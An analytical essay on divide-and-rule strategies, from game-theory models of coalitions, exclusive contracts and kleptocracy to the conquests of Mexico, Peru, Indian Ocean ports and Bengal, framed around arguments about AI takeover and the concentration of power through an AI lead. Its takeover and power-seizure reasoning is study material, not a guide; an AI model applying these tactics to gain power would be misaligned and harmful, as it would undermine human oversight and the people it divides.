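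The company's technical position did not protect it from the government, and it had to rely on a court. Competition among AI companies weakened its position further, because the department could get similar models from OpenAI and others. Rivalry thus makes it harder for any one company to dictate terms to a government or to refuse its demands.

Competition authorities can block mergers and seek to break up a dominant company, and regulators can make it share access or submit to inspections. These powers work slowly. A five-year case is of little use against a lead that becomes decisive in two years, unless a court imposes temporary measures. Officials may also hesitate to weaken a company they see as essential in a contest with another country.

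Elections and courts are the main limits on a government. They work only if officials, police and soldiers obey the law when a leader tells them to break it. Replacing those people with AI systems loyal to the leader would remove this protection, even if the constitution stayed the same. A leading AI company without an army would still face a government that has one, but a government that controlled both the best AI and the army would have little to fear at home. Resistance would then have to come from other countries.

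## Why does division among rivals help a stronger actor?

Countries can resist a stronger one only if enough of them act together. Suppose a leader has a strength of 5 and each of its three rivals has 2, where strength could mean soldiers, economic output or computing power. Together the rivals have 6, which is enough to stop the leader, but any two have only 4.

The leader therefore needs to remove only one rival from the coalition. If it persuades one to stay neutral, it faces the other two with 5 against 4. If it absorbs one instead, as small European forces did when they recruited local allies in Mexico, Peru and India, it has 7 against 4. After absorbing a second, it has 9 against 2.

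A leader may need to offer a rival very little to keep it neutral. Suppose that each of three rivals would lose 3 by resisting and 10 by being defeated. A rival that stays neutral loses nothing if the leader keeps a promise to leave it alone, whereas it would lose 3 even in a successful coalition. But the leader will be much harder to resist once it has beaten the other two, and it may then break its promise.

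### Why rivals wait for one another

The coalition can fail even if the leader makes no offers. Resistance works only if all three rivals resist. If a rival thinks each of the others will join with probability p, it spends 3 for a p² chance of saving 10. Resisting is worthwhile only if p is above about 55 per cent.

Dividing the same strength among more rivals makes it harder for them to challenge the leader. A single rival with a strength of 6 wouldn't have to rely on anyone else. If six rivals had a strength of 1 each, all six would have to join, because five would only equal the leader. A rival would then have to be about 79 per cent sure that each of the others would join.

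Adding a fourth rival with a strength of 2 means that any three are enough, so each can hope to avoid the cost of 3 by letting the others resist. If all four rely on the others, nobody resists. But the leader now has to buy off two rivals instead of one.

Legal scholars and economists use two standard games to study these problems. The three rivals above are in a stag hunt, where everyone does best if all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone loses out. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In a prisoners' dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, so cooperation is possible only if the players expect to deal with one another again.

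Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010), in *Divide and Conquer*, use both games to classify tactics in areas as different as labour law, imperialism and antitrust. They add an outsider who will be worse off if the players cooperate. The outsider can sabotage their communication, pay bribes or impose penalties.

The best tactic depends on why the players cooperate. In a stag hunt, breaking their communication may be enough, because each will desert if it doubts that the others will turn up. In a repeated prisoners' dilemma, the outsider has to make deserting worth more than future cooperation. If a player expects cooperation to bring it 2 a year for ten years and could gain 5 immediately by deserting, the outsider has to add a bribe of more than 15.

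### Exclusive contracts

A company can divide its customers in a similar way. The American aluminium producer Alcoa got electricity companies to promise not to supply rival aluminium makers. The *Lorain Journal*, a newspaper, refused to print advertisements from businesses that also advertised with its competitor.

Economists and lawyers of the Chicago School doubted that a company could profit from such deals merely by keeping a competitor out. A buyer will want compensation for giving up the chance of a lower price, and the buyer's loss is larger than the monopolist's profit. This is because buyers purchase less at the monopoly price and lose the benefit of the purchases they forgo, while the monopolist earns nothing on them.

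In *Naked Exclusion* (1991), Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley found a gap in this argument. A new competitor often needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. If there are 100 customers and the competitor needs 15, the monopolist can keep it out by signing up 86 and doesn't have to compensate the other 14.

In a smaller example, an established company, the incumbent, earns 6 from each of three buyers. Each buyer loses 8 without competition, and a new competitor needs at least two buyers who are free to switch.

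| What the incumbent does | Cost | Profit protected | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays two buyers 8 each | 16 | 18 | Gains 2 |
| Compensates all three buyers | 24 | 18 | Loses 6 |
| Approaches the buyers one at a time | Almost 0 | 18 | Gains almost 18 |

In the first row, the two buyers who sign are no worse off, but the third gets no payment and still pays the monopoly price. Together, the three buyers lose 24 and receive 16. If they bargained as a group, they would ask for at least 24, which the incumbent couldn't afford.

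The third buyer could also protect itself with a side payment. Competition is worth 16 to the other two, and the incumbent can offer them at most 18. If the third buyer pays them slightly more than 2 to refuse, they do better by refusing than by accepting, and the third buyer keeps nearly 6 of the 8 it would otherwise lose.

The last row is the most surprising because the first two buyers sign for almost nothing. If the first buyer refuses, the incumbent can still pay the other two 16 and keep its monopoly, so refusing achieves nothing. Once the first buyer has signed, the second gains nothing by refusing either, because the incumbent can pay the third 8 to protect the 12 it earns from the second and third buyers.

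Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected errors in the original analysis in 2000. They showed that the incumbent's success depends heavily on whether it can make different offers to different buyers or approach them in sequence. If it must make everyone the same offer at the same time, it can succeed only if the buyers fail to coordinate. A buyer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, because no competitor will appear anyway. But if all the buyers expect the others to refuse, they all refuse.

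In their reply, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) accepted the corrections and stressed that exclusion is normally unprofitable and works only under limited conditions. The result in the three-buyer example depends on the numbers chosen. With the same profit and loss per customer, buying 86 of 100 signatures would cost the incumbent 688 and protect only 600 in profit. It would then have to rely on the buyers' pessimism or approach them one at a time.

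A new AI developer needs many customers to recover the cost of training its models. An established developer could therefore make entry harder by signing long exclusive contracts with the largest buyers. These contracts would do little against a company that publishes an open-weight model and pays for it with revenue from another business.

A defendant can exploit the same kind of shared cost. Suppose two people each have a claim worth 10, and going to court costs 12 whether one or both sue. If both sue, each receives 4 after costs, but one suing alone would lose 2. The defendant offers the first slightly more than 4 and the second almost nothing. The first does better by accepting, and the second would then lose money by suing.

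*Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2007) shows that plaintiffs facing the same defendant settle for less than their claims are jointly worth. The shortfall grows when there are more plaintiffs or when the defendant approaches them one after another.

### How an unpopular ruler stays in power

*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) uses a similar argument to explain how rulers can steal from nearly everyone and stay in power. One example is Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo for more than three decades. Citizens have to cooperate to remove such a ruler. If one group calls for his removal, he can tax that group more heavily and use the money to win over the others.

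Suppose a ruler takes 10 a year from each of two groups, and both must act to remove him. If the first group proposes removing him, he offers to stop taxing the second group and to pay it 1, which he funds by raising the first group's tax from 10 to 11. The second group is then better off keeping him. The first group expects this and never makes the proposal, so the ruler keeps collecting 20 without paying anyone.

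A visitor to this country would see no bribes or punishments, because the threat alone is enough. This makes divide and rule hard to measure. Rivals may be quiet because they are content, or because each knows that the first to object would be punished.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the tactic works better when the ruler has outside income, such as foreign aid or money from natural resources, and when the opposing groups are shortsighted. A government with large revenues from AI would have the same advantage as one with oil. In the example, a more patient second group would consider that the ruler could start taxing it again once the danger had passed.

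Keeping people divided can also cost a ruler money. The political scientist Brenton Kenkel uses a model, described on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, to dispute the usual view that a conqueror who demands tribute gains when the conquered groups fight one another. An obvious reason to doubt that view is that groups putting their effort into fighting produce less for anyone to take. A company or country that earns money by selling AI abroad likewise has some interest in its customers' prosperity.

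### What defeats the tactic?

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, tested divide and rule in a laboratory. One participant played a leader and two others could resist. The leader could take 6 units from one of them, the victim. Of these, 3 were destroyed, the leader kept 2, and the other participant, the beneficiary, received 1. The attempt failed only if both the victim and the beneficiary paid to challenge it.

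A purely selfish beneficiary would never give up money to stop unfairness, but some people dislike unfairness enough to do it. Weingast (1997), whose theory inspired the experiment, stressed that people who deal with one another repeatedly can learn to resist together. Cason and Mui found that repetition reduced divide and rule, but leaders still chose it at least half the time.

Repetition also helps the leader. If a beneficiary challenged the leader in one round, the leader tended to make that person the victim in a later round. In another version, the computer reassigned the participants' labels every round, so the leader couldn't tell who had resisted before, and beneficiaries resisted significantly more often. This suggests that members of a real coalition will find it easier to refuse a stronger actor's offers if that actor cannot single them out afterwards.

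Communication helped more, substantially reducing divide and rule even in the repeated games. The two participants could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, although nothing forced them to keep their word. The beneficiary's message mattered most, because the victim already had a reason to resist and mainly needed to know whether the beneficiary would join in.

Communication protects rivals less reliably when the stronger side can respond with selective offers. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) report an experiment on exclusive contracts. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, communication among the buyers made exclusion less likely and the seller's offers more generous. When buyers could communicate but the seller could make them different offers, exclusion was more likely than when the offers had to be the same.

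Rules that require equal treatment can therefore protect a group whose members don't fully trust one another. In the three-buyer example, an incumbent that must offer 8 to everyone would have to pay 24 to protect 18. Many trade agreements contain a similar rule, the most-favoured-nation clause, which requires a country to extend its best terms to all the other members. The rule doesn't prevent an offer that is equally bad for everyone, so the buyers still need to expect one another to refuse if they are to resist it.

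A binding commitment solves this problem more directly. If the three buyers sign a contract not to accept any exclusive deal separately, the incumbent cannot buy off any one of them. Trade unions try to do the same through joint bargaining. After American airlines used bankruptcy proceedings to demand concessions from particular unions, some of those unions formed Airline Workers United, which brought together workers from different occupations and companies.

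Countries find such commitments harder, because no court can reliably force them to honour a treaty. They can discourage desertion by placing troops on one another's territory or by sharing industries that none of them could quickly replace. These arrangements take years to build, and the countries may not have that long if the lead grows quickly.

### How often have states combined against a rising power?

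In international relations, balancing means that weaker states join forces or arm themselves to check a stronger one. Many theorists have expected states to balance regularly, because a state that ignores a growing threat risks losing its independence.

*The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), edited by Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and William Wohlforth, tested this expectation outside modern Europe. Its case studies include the ancient Near East, Greece, Rome, India and China. States often tried to balance against a stronger power but often failed, and Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin came to dominate their neighbours. Across the cases, systems with one dominant power were roughly as common as balanced ones.

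The editors and their co-authors describe some of the same obstacles that appear in the models. Each state wanted others to bear the burden, and states disagreed about who posed the greatest threat. Weaker states also found it politically difficult to copy the reforms that had made the leader strong. A dominant power was often limited by its own difficulty in governing what it had conquered, or by the arrival of new states from outside the region.

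Qin is a particularly clear case. It annexed its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. The last, Qi, had stayed out of the fighting while the others fell, and ancient Chinese histories report that Qin had bribed people at Qi's court to keep it neutral. When Qin's army arrived, Qi surrendered with little resistance.

Jack Levy and William Thompson think balance-of-power theory applies to some systems and not to others. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), they studied alliances among the great powers over five centuries. In Europe, states often formed coalitions against the leading land power, including France under Louis XIV and Napoleon. Coalitions against the leading sea power were much rarer, and other states were more likely to ally with it than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this was because sea powers wanted access to markets more than they wanted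 other great powers' territory.

These results support the theory well as an account of Europe. They are less reassuring about a lead in AI, because a country that outgrows the others through trade and technology may look more like a sea power than an invading army. Its rivals might see it as a useful supplier and compete for its favour until they were too weak to do anything else.

History shows that countries don't always form a coalition when they would benefit from one. It also gives little support to the idea that a strong leader can always keep its rivals apart. The historical record is not enough to estimate how likely countries would be to balance against an AI leader, because the cases differ too much and researchers disagree about what counts as balancing or dominance.

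### When division makes rivals stronger

Division can also push rivals to improve. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman compares European politics after the Middle Ages to a tournament in which rulers repeatedly fought for territory and glory. They spent heavily on war, learned from each campaign and copied one another's best weapons. Over centuries, this made Europeans exceptionally good at using gunpowder.

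In Hoffman's explanation, rulers had to be evenly matched as well as divided, because a weak ruler has little reason to enter a contest they are sure to lose, which leaves a strong ruler little reason to improve. They also had to be able to raise a lot of money and adopt new methods easily. China, by contrast, was often united under one government, and many of its wars were with nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were less useful.

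The historian Walter Scheidel extends the argument beyond war in *Escape from Rome* (2019). After the Roman Empire fell, no state again ruled most of Europe's people. Scheidel argues that this lasting division made room for economic and intellectual change, because no single ruler could stop a new idea everywhere. Columbus, for example, failed to win support from the king of Portugal but later won it in Castile.

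In the strength example, competition could change which coalitions are strong enough to win. Suppose the three rivals compete so hard that each grows by 5 per cent a year while the leader grows by 2 per cent. After about eight years, any two of them together are stronger than the leader, so it can no longer win by buying off one. If the leader acts before then, competing will have helped the rivals less than an alliance would have.

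Competition among European states took centuries to produce a military advantage, and their wars killed enormous numbers of people. That advantage mainly harmed people outside Europe. Hoffman and Scheidel therefore give a stronger reason to expect divided rivals to innovate than to expect them to catch up with a leader that is already far ahead and improving quickly.

Division among the leaders can help everyone else. Customers get more of the gains when several sellers offer similar products, as competition between AI developers has already shown. Weaker states can also benefit politically. If two leaders each have a strength of 5, a state with a strength of 2 can give either one a 7 to 5 advantage. Each leader then has a reason to offer the weaker state good terms and to stop the other leader from absorbing it.

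This protection fails if the leaders agree to share the gains. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, but they divided Poland among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795, until it no longer existed as a state. Competing AI companies could similarly agree to keep prices high, although competition law forbids this in most rich countries.

### Would the winners turn on one another?

A coalition strong enough to leave everyone else behind might be unstable. In Davidson's example of 100 equal partners, 51 leave the other 49 behind and then risk splitting 26 against 25. If the smallest possible majority broke away each time, the group would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2.

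People who foresee this might prefer never to start, but their foresight doesn't necessarily protect all 100. Two equal partners are stable because neither can outgrow the other, but three are unstable because two can leave the third behind. Four are stable if everyone looks ahead, because any majority that left someone out would have three members and would then break up itself. The same reasoning makes groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 stable. So 64 partners who look ahead could leave the other 36 behind without splitting further.

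This result depends on the partners being unwilling to gamble. Suppose 33 of the 64 consider breaking away. They know that 32 of them could later drop one member, but each has only a one-in-33 chance of being dropped and would otherwise nearly double its share, so many would take the risk. Forethought's essay includes this among its four replies to the objection and compares it to a coup, whose leaders set a precedent that others may later use against them.

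Another reply is that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together. Democracies that joined forces to outgrow authoritarian states might reasonably doubt that half of them would later have as strong a reason to exclude the other half. Davidson finds this reply especially convincing, and it has some historical support. But the Soviet Union and China, both communist, formed an alliance in 1950 and became enemies within about a decade.

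The members might also use AI to make commitments they couldn't break. For instance, they could give AI systems control of important exports and design them to keep trade open whatever any single government wanted. No such system exists, and if one did, the 49 actors outside the bloc could use similar commitments to attract wavering members and build a majority of their own.

The final reply, which Davidson also finds especially convincing, is that the leader might be a single country. If 51 per cent of its economy tried to leave the other 49 per cent behind, its government could stop the majority. This removes the danger of a split among allies, but everyone in the country then depends on whoever controls the government.

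## How did small forces conquer large societies?

Between 1519 and 1533, two Spanish expeditions, each starting with a few hundred men, brought down the two largest empires in the Americas. A few years earlier, Portuguese fleets had seized some of the most valuable ports in the Indian Ocean with about a thousand soldiers. Kokotajlo uses these three episodes, led by Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, to argue that a conqueror need not be stronger than everyone else combined. The conqueror in a fourth episode, at Plassey in Bengal in 1757, was the East India Company.

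### Winning one ally at a time

Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons alone explain these conquests. He asks readers to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

He guesses that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. The Portuguese had spent about a century sailing around Africa, capturing ports and building forts. The Spaniards had gained experience in conquering the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders from another continent.

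In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as persuading people to obey. A conqueror has to become a better "Schelling point" than the other claimants to power. A Schelling point is a choice people settle on because each expects the others to make it. If most towns expect a newcomer to win, each has a reason to join early. The conqueror must also win battles, but can fight rivals one at a time and use the people gained from each victory in the next battle.

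Suppose an invader has a strength of 3 and faces ten towns with a strength of 2 each. Together the towns have 20 and would easily win. But if they fight separately, and each defeated town adds 1 to the invader's strength, the invader has 9 after six victories. The last four towns have only 8 between them, so they would lose even if they all allied.

One reader of Kokotajlo's talk compared this to the spread of a disease. Once each conquest makes the next one easier, the size of the final empire depends more on the number of people left to conquer than on the size of the first advantage. But this requires defeated people to fight for the victor. If the invader instead lost half a point of strength in each battle and gained no recruits, its strength would fall to 2 after two victories, and it could not count on winning a third.

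### Mexico and the enemies of the Aztecs

Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec empire had several million people but was loosely organized. Three allied cities, led by Tenochtitlan, collected tribute from hundreds of towns and mostly left local rulers in place. The Totonacs, who lived near the coast and resented the tribute, were among the first to support Cortés.

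Cortés's most important ally was Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo describes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) how the Tlaxcalans and their Otomi allies fought the Spaniards in September 1519 and then joined them. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country and of Aztec warfare, food, and a safe place to retreat.

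In November 1519 Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. The following summer the city's inhabitants drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, and the survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. The Aztecs then offered Tlaxcala an alliance against them, and some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted to accept. If those leaders had prevailed, the expedition would probably have ended.

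Cortés returned with a much larger coalition. A struggle over the throne had divided Texcoco, one of the empire's three ruling cities, and one contender brought his followers to the Spanish side. The final siege lasted 75 days and ended on 13 August 1521. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* puts the number of Spaniards at a few thousand.

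On either count, Spaniards made up less than 5 per cent of the army that took the city. Sixteenth-century army figures are unreliable, but the general proportion is not in doubt. The conquest is much less surprising if one compares the two coalitions that fought, rather than 500 Spaniards with several million Aztec subjects.

### Peru after a civil war

Pizarro won his first victory almost without local help. In November 1532 he reached the town of Cajamarca with 168 soldiers. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war and had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Atahualpa agreed to meet the Spaniards and brought several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. Pizarro's men attacked from the buildings around the square, killed many people and captured Atahualpa.

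The Inca army outside the town did not counter-attack, partly because an attack might have led to Atahualpa's death. He kept giving orders from captivity, and people obeyed them, so Pizarro could use the Incas' chain of command to protect himself for months. In Mexico, by contrast, Cortés had to assemble a coalition town by town.

Allies became essential to the Spaniards after they executed Atahualpa in 1533. Huáscar's supporters in Cusco, the capital, welcomed the Spaniards as a way to get rid of Atahualpa's generals. Pizarro recognised Manco Inca, another of Atahualpa's half-brothers, as ruler. The Cañari and the Huanca, whom the Incas had conquered only a few generations earlier, provided warriors, porters and food.

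Manco turned against the Spaniards in 1536 and besieged about 190 of them in Cusco with a huge army. His forces destroyed four columns of reinforcements, which had to pass through narrow mountain valleys where horses were of little use. But he could not retake the city. Thousands of native allies supported the Spaniards. Pizarro had ties to the people of Huaylas through his Inca partner, and they sent warriors to help him hold Lima.

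By this time, the Incas had known the Spaniards for four years and had learned to fight them in the mountains, so surprise cannot explain why Manco failed. He again faced a coalition, and the Spaniards could bring more men by sea. His successors held out in the remote region of Vilcabamba until 1572.

### Rival ports in the Indian Ocean

The Portuguese had the more limited aim of holding the ports that Asian trade passed through, an early attempt to control chokepoints. No single state ruled these ports, and some competed fiercely. On India's south-west coast, the powerful city of Calicut opposed the Portuguese, while its smaller rival Cochin allied with them.

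Some Portuguese chroniclers wrote that when Calicut attacked Cochin in 1504, about 100 Portuguese held off 80,000 men. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021) estimates that about 130 Portuguese and Cochin's own small army faced at most 5,000. By that estimate, the attackers outnumbered the Portuguese by less than 40 to 1 instead of 800 to 1, and counting Cochin's soldiers lowers the ratio further. The defenders also fought among rivers and swamps, where only a few attackers could reach them at once.

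Albuquerque captured Goa in 1510 and Melaka, in what is now Malaysia, in 1511. A Hindu sea captain named Timoji encouraged the attack on Goa and brought his own men. Some of Melaka's foreign merchants, who were unhappy with its sultan, also helped the Portuguese.

Albuquerque had not completed his plan by 1513, contrary to what Kokotajlo writes. He failed that year to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and gained lasting control of Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. Merchants could still send spices through the Red Sea to Egypt and the Mediterranean. From the 1530s, the Sultanate of Aceh in Sumatra revived its pepper trade and fought the Portuguese with Ottoman weapons.

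Portuguese ships were much better than their opponents' at carrying and firing heavy guns, but de Jesus finds that any general Portuguese superiority on land faded after the first two decades of the sixteenth century. Chinese forces defeated a Portuguese fleet in 1522 and copied its artillery. In 1546, an official identified more than 130 smuggled Portuguese cannons in kingdoms around Cochin. A year later, Governor João de Castro and 1,800 men met a Gujarati army of about 5,000. He began to pursue it but turned back when he realised that it was drawing him away from his ships.

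Several Indian states eventually combined against the Portuguese, but acting together was not enough to take Goa or Chaul. In 1570 and 1571, Bijapur, Ahmadnagar and some smaller powers attacked four Portuguese fortresses at about the same time. The Portuguese held Goa and Chaul because the allies could not stop them from sending reinforcements by sea. The Portuguese also negotiated with the attackers' enemies, and some Indian chronicles attribute Ahmadnagar's withdrawal mainly to bribery.

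### A company takes Bengal

Bengal was one of the richest parts of India. By the 1750s its ruler, the nawab, was in practice almost independent of the weakened Mughal Empire. Robert Clive, an officer of the British East India Company, fought the army of Nawab Siraj ud-Daulah at Plassey in June 1757. Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, two-thirds of them Indian, and the nawab had roughly 50,000.

Clive had settled much of the outcome before the battle through a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's chief commanders. The Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading bankers, supported the plot. Mir Jafar kept his troops, a large part of the nawab's army, out of the fighting. The Company lost about two dozen men, and Mir Jafar became nawab.

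In return, he had to pay the Company about £2.5 million, and Clive personally received £234,000. In 1764, the Company defeated an alliance of the Mughal emperor, the ruler of Awadh and a former nawab of Bengal at Buxar. The following year, the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It could then use this revenue to hire more Indian soldiers, and by the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India.

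Of the four conquests, Bengal most closely fits the idea of a lead that funds its own growth. The Company, a private firm, used the income from one victory to build an army that could defeat a coalition. But it had state help at the start, when British warships and some royal troops helped Clive recapture Calcutta a few months before Plassey.

### Why didn't the locals divide the invaders?

The conquerors were badly divided themselves. Cortés had left Cuba against the governor's wishes and had to defeat a force about twice the size of his own sent to arrest him. Pizarro's men fought a civil war while they were still conquering Peru. Albuquerque took Melaka against the orders of a rival commander, and his enemies at court later had him replaced.

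Kokotajlo finds it astonishing that no local ruler exploited these quarrels. He thinks skilful diplomacy is only part of the reason and that the invaders were presumably "united in the ways that mattered", but he doesn't say what those ways were.

Small Spanish forces may have succeeded partly because defeated Spaniards could easily join the Spaniards who had beaten them. When Cortés beat the men who had come to arrest him, most of them joined his army because he could offer them a share of the Aztecs' wealth. A local ruler could rarely make a Spaniard a better offer. Both factions also served the same king, and he was likely to forgive a rebel who brought him an empire.

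Some local rulers tried to exploit divisions among the Spaniards. Moctezuma exchanged messages with the Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, and Inca leaders backed different sides in the Spaniards' civil war. But the Spaniards could receive ships, horses and men from overseas whichever side won, while a defeated Aztec or Inca faction had no reserves elsewhere.

### Steel, horses and experience

The military historian John Guilmartin credited much of the Spanish victory in Peru to steel weapons, horses and the Spaniards' ability to fight as a team, and much less of it to guns. De Jesus quotes his judgement that "the Spanish could probably have overthrown the Incas without gunpowder". Kokotajlo estimates that an early handgun could take about two minutes to reload.

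At Cajamarca, 168 men captured Atahualpa among thousands of his followers, and no Spaniard died. It is hard to see how they could have captured him without steel or horses, which supports Guilmartin. Steel armour mattered less in Mexico, where many Spaniards switched to Aztec cloth armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good.

Weapons explain how the Spaniards could win a battle, but they don't explain as well how a few hundred men could control millions of people afterwards. Manco's victories in the mountains also show that an advantage in open country could disappear elsewhere.

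The historian Matthew Restall gives more weight to native peoples' own decisions. His 2003 book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that they made shrewd choices in pursuit of their own aims, according to Publishers Weekly's review. Because they fought on both sides and vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, the conquest was in many respects a civil war among them. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, complains that earlier historians had already disproved many of Restall's myths and that he sometimes attacks straw men. This criticism concerns the book's originality and does not refute its account of the native allies.

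Restall also denies that Cortés and Pizarro were exceptional men. Spaniards in the Caribbean had already routinely seized local rulers, sought allies and used public violence to frighten people. This supports Kokotajlo's point about experience, since conquests that relied on methods ordinary captains had practised for decades didn't require three military geniuses. It would also explain why Pizarro's plan looked so much like Cortés's.

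The Spaniards' experience helped them most at the first meeting. Cortés knew that he wanted an empire, but the Tlaxcalans could reasonably see his men as useful foreign fighters. People who had watched the Spaniards for a few years, as Manco had, could judge them better.

### How much did disease matter?

Kokotajlo's first version of the argument mentioned disease only briefly. In a comment, Matthew Barnett objected that the main cause of the American conquests was smallpox and other Old World diseases, to which Europeans had some immunity and Indigenous Americans had none. He thought that a society that loses most of its people also loses its leaders and its ability to organise, and that the conquests are therefore little evidence of what a small lead in technology or strategy can achieve.

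The first of Kokotajlo's three replies was that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success in Asia. Barnett answered that Albuquerque had taken ports rather than civilisations. Kokotajlo responded that Melaka was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than the Portuguese had.

His second reply was that if a small force had conquered a society 10,000 times its size, and disease had killed 90 per cent of that society, the force had still conquered one 1,000 times its size. This assumes that a society's strength falls only in proportion to its population. Barnett's point was that an army with a tenth of its soldiers and no commanders has much less than a tenth of its former strength.

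Estimates that about 90 per cent of the population died usually cover the whole sixteenth century, with several epidemics, so they are too high for the years of conquest. Kokotajlo thought about half the population might have died in the first epidemic, and many estimates for central Mexico are lower. He compared it with the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, yet small bands of foreigners did not take over Europe's kingdoms.

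The third reply, about timing, is the strongest for Mexico. Disease cannot explain Cortés's early progress, because smallpox didn't reach the Aztec heartland until the autumn of 1520. By then, he had allied with Tlaxcala, held Moctezuma captive for months and escaped from Tenochtitlan.

Smallpox later helped Cortés greatly. It killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, who had ruled for about 80 days. It also killed many of the Spaniards' allies, including one of Tlaxcala's main leaders, and several towns asked Cortés to choose their next ruler. He gained influence over his own coalition because the disease was killing his allies but few of his Spaniards.

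In Peru, disease probably caused the division that Pizarro exploited. An epidemic, which many historians believe was smallpox, killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in the 1520s, and Atahualpa and Huáscar then fought a war over the succession. If disease did cause the division, it makes little sense to treat the two as competing explanations for the conquest.

Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but removed it after reading three long histories. He should have kept it for Peru. For Mexico, the evidence suggests that without smallpox Cortés could still have built a powerful coalition but might not have won the siege, and Spain would have found the country much harder to rule afterwards.

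### Did Europeans have a general advantage?

Hoffman argues that Europeans were able to conquer other societies because constant warfare had made them exceptionally good with gunpowder. This is one version of the "military revolution" thesis, which the political scientist J. C. Sharman rejects for the period before the Industrial Revolution. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019) calls European expansion "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination".

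Sharman points out that the large, drilled armies of the military revolution rarely left Europe. Small expeditions did most of the fighting overseas, and private adventurers or companies organised many of them. In an earlier article, *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he attributes their success to their ability to find local allies and, above all, to their deference to powerful states. According to a publisher's summary in Arab News's *What We Are Reading Today*, his book also cites disease in the Americas and many Asian rulers' greater interest in land than in the sea.

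Gujarat is an example of that last point. Its sultans drew their power from land, and the historian Michael Pearson argued that they had little interest in fighting over maritime trade. De Jesus notes that newer research finds this view too simple, because many sultans welcomed and looked after merchants. Even so, tolerating a Portuguese fort on its coast was often easier for a land power than building a fleet to remove it.

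Sharman argues that, outside the Americas, Europeans held little more than coastal ports until well into the eighteenth century, often only because the local ruler allowed it (summarised in RealClearHistory's *Historically Speaking, Did the West Really Win?*, 2019). When they challenged a strong state, they could lose badly. The Chinese commander Koxinga drove the Dutch from Taiwan in 1662. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, asked the emperor Aurangzeb for a pardon and paid a fine.

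The same Company won at Plassey only 67 years after that pardon. It had better soldiers, because wars with the French had led both sides to train Indian troops in European methods. But Aurangzeb's empire had also broken into rival states after he died in 1707, and a conspiracy in Bengal no longer brought a Mughal army against the Company. The comparison is imperfect because both the weapons and the politics changed, but it is among the best evidence in these cases that fragmentation made a large difference.

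Sharman's argument is strongest for Asia before about 1750. De Jesus broadly agrees with him but cites an exception in 1512, when Albuquerque retook a fort near Goa with pikemen and gunners trained in the latest European formations. The argument is weaker for the second half of the eighteenth century, when British finance, artillery and control of the sea mattered more in India. It also doesn't explain the fall of the Aztecs and Incas, since neither Cortés nor Pizarro won by deferring to the state he attacked.

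### Peoples without a capital to capture

Several peoples who had no common ruler held out against the Spaniards far longer than the great empires did, so division alone did not make conquest easy.

| People | First major Spanish campaign | End of independence | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aztecs | 1519 | 1521 | 2 |
| Incas | 1532 | 1572 (Cusco fell in 1533) | 40 |
| Chichimecas of northern Mexico | 1550 | About 1590 | 40 |
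| Maya of Yucatán and Petén | 1527 | 1697 | 170 |
| Mapuche of southern Chile | 1550 | 1883, to independent Chile | 333 |

The Mapuche lived in many small communities under their own chiefs and chose joint leaders in wartime. Lautaro had worked for the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia and learned how his cavalry fought. In 1553, he led the force that killed Valdivia. In 1598, Mapuche warriors killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who had captured the last Inca ruler. The Spaniards then lost all their main towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 they accepted the river as a border.

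Like the Incas, the Mapuche suffered severe epidemics and faced Spanish steel and horses. They adopted horses and became skilled riders. They had no emperor to seize and no tax system to take over, so victory in one valley gave the Spanish little control over the next. An agreement with one chief did not bind the others.

The Chichimecas, a Spanish name for several mostly nomadic peoples, attacked the roads to the silver mines of Zacatecas. Spain had a strong reason to defeat them but could not do so in several decades of fighting. In the 1580s, its officials began to offer food, clothing and land in return for peace. This worked much better, though Spain had to reach a deal with one group after another.

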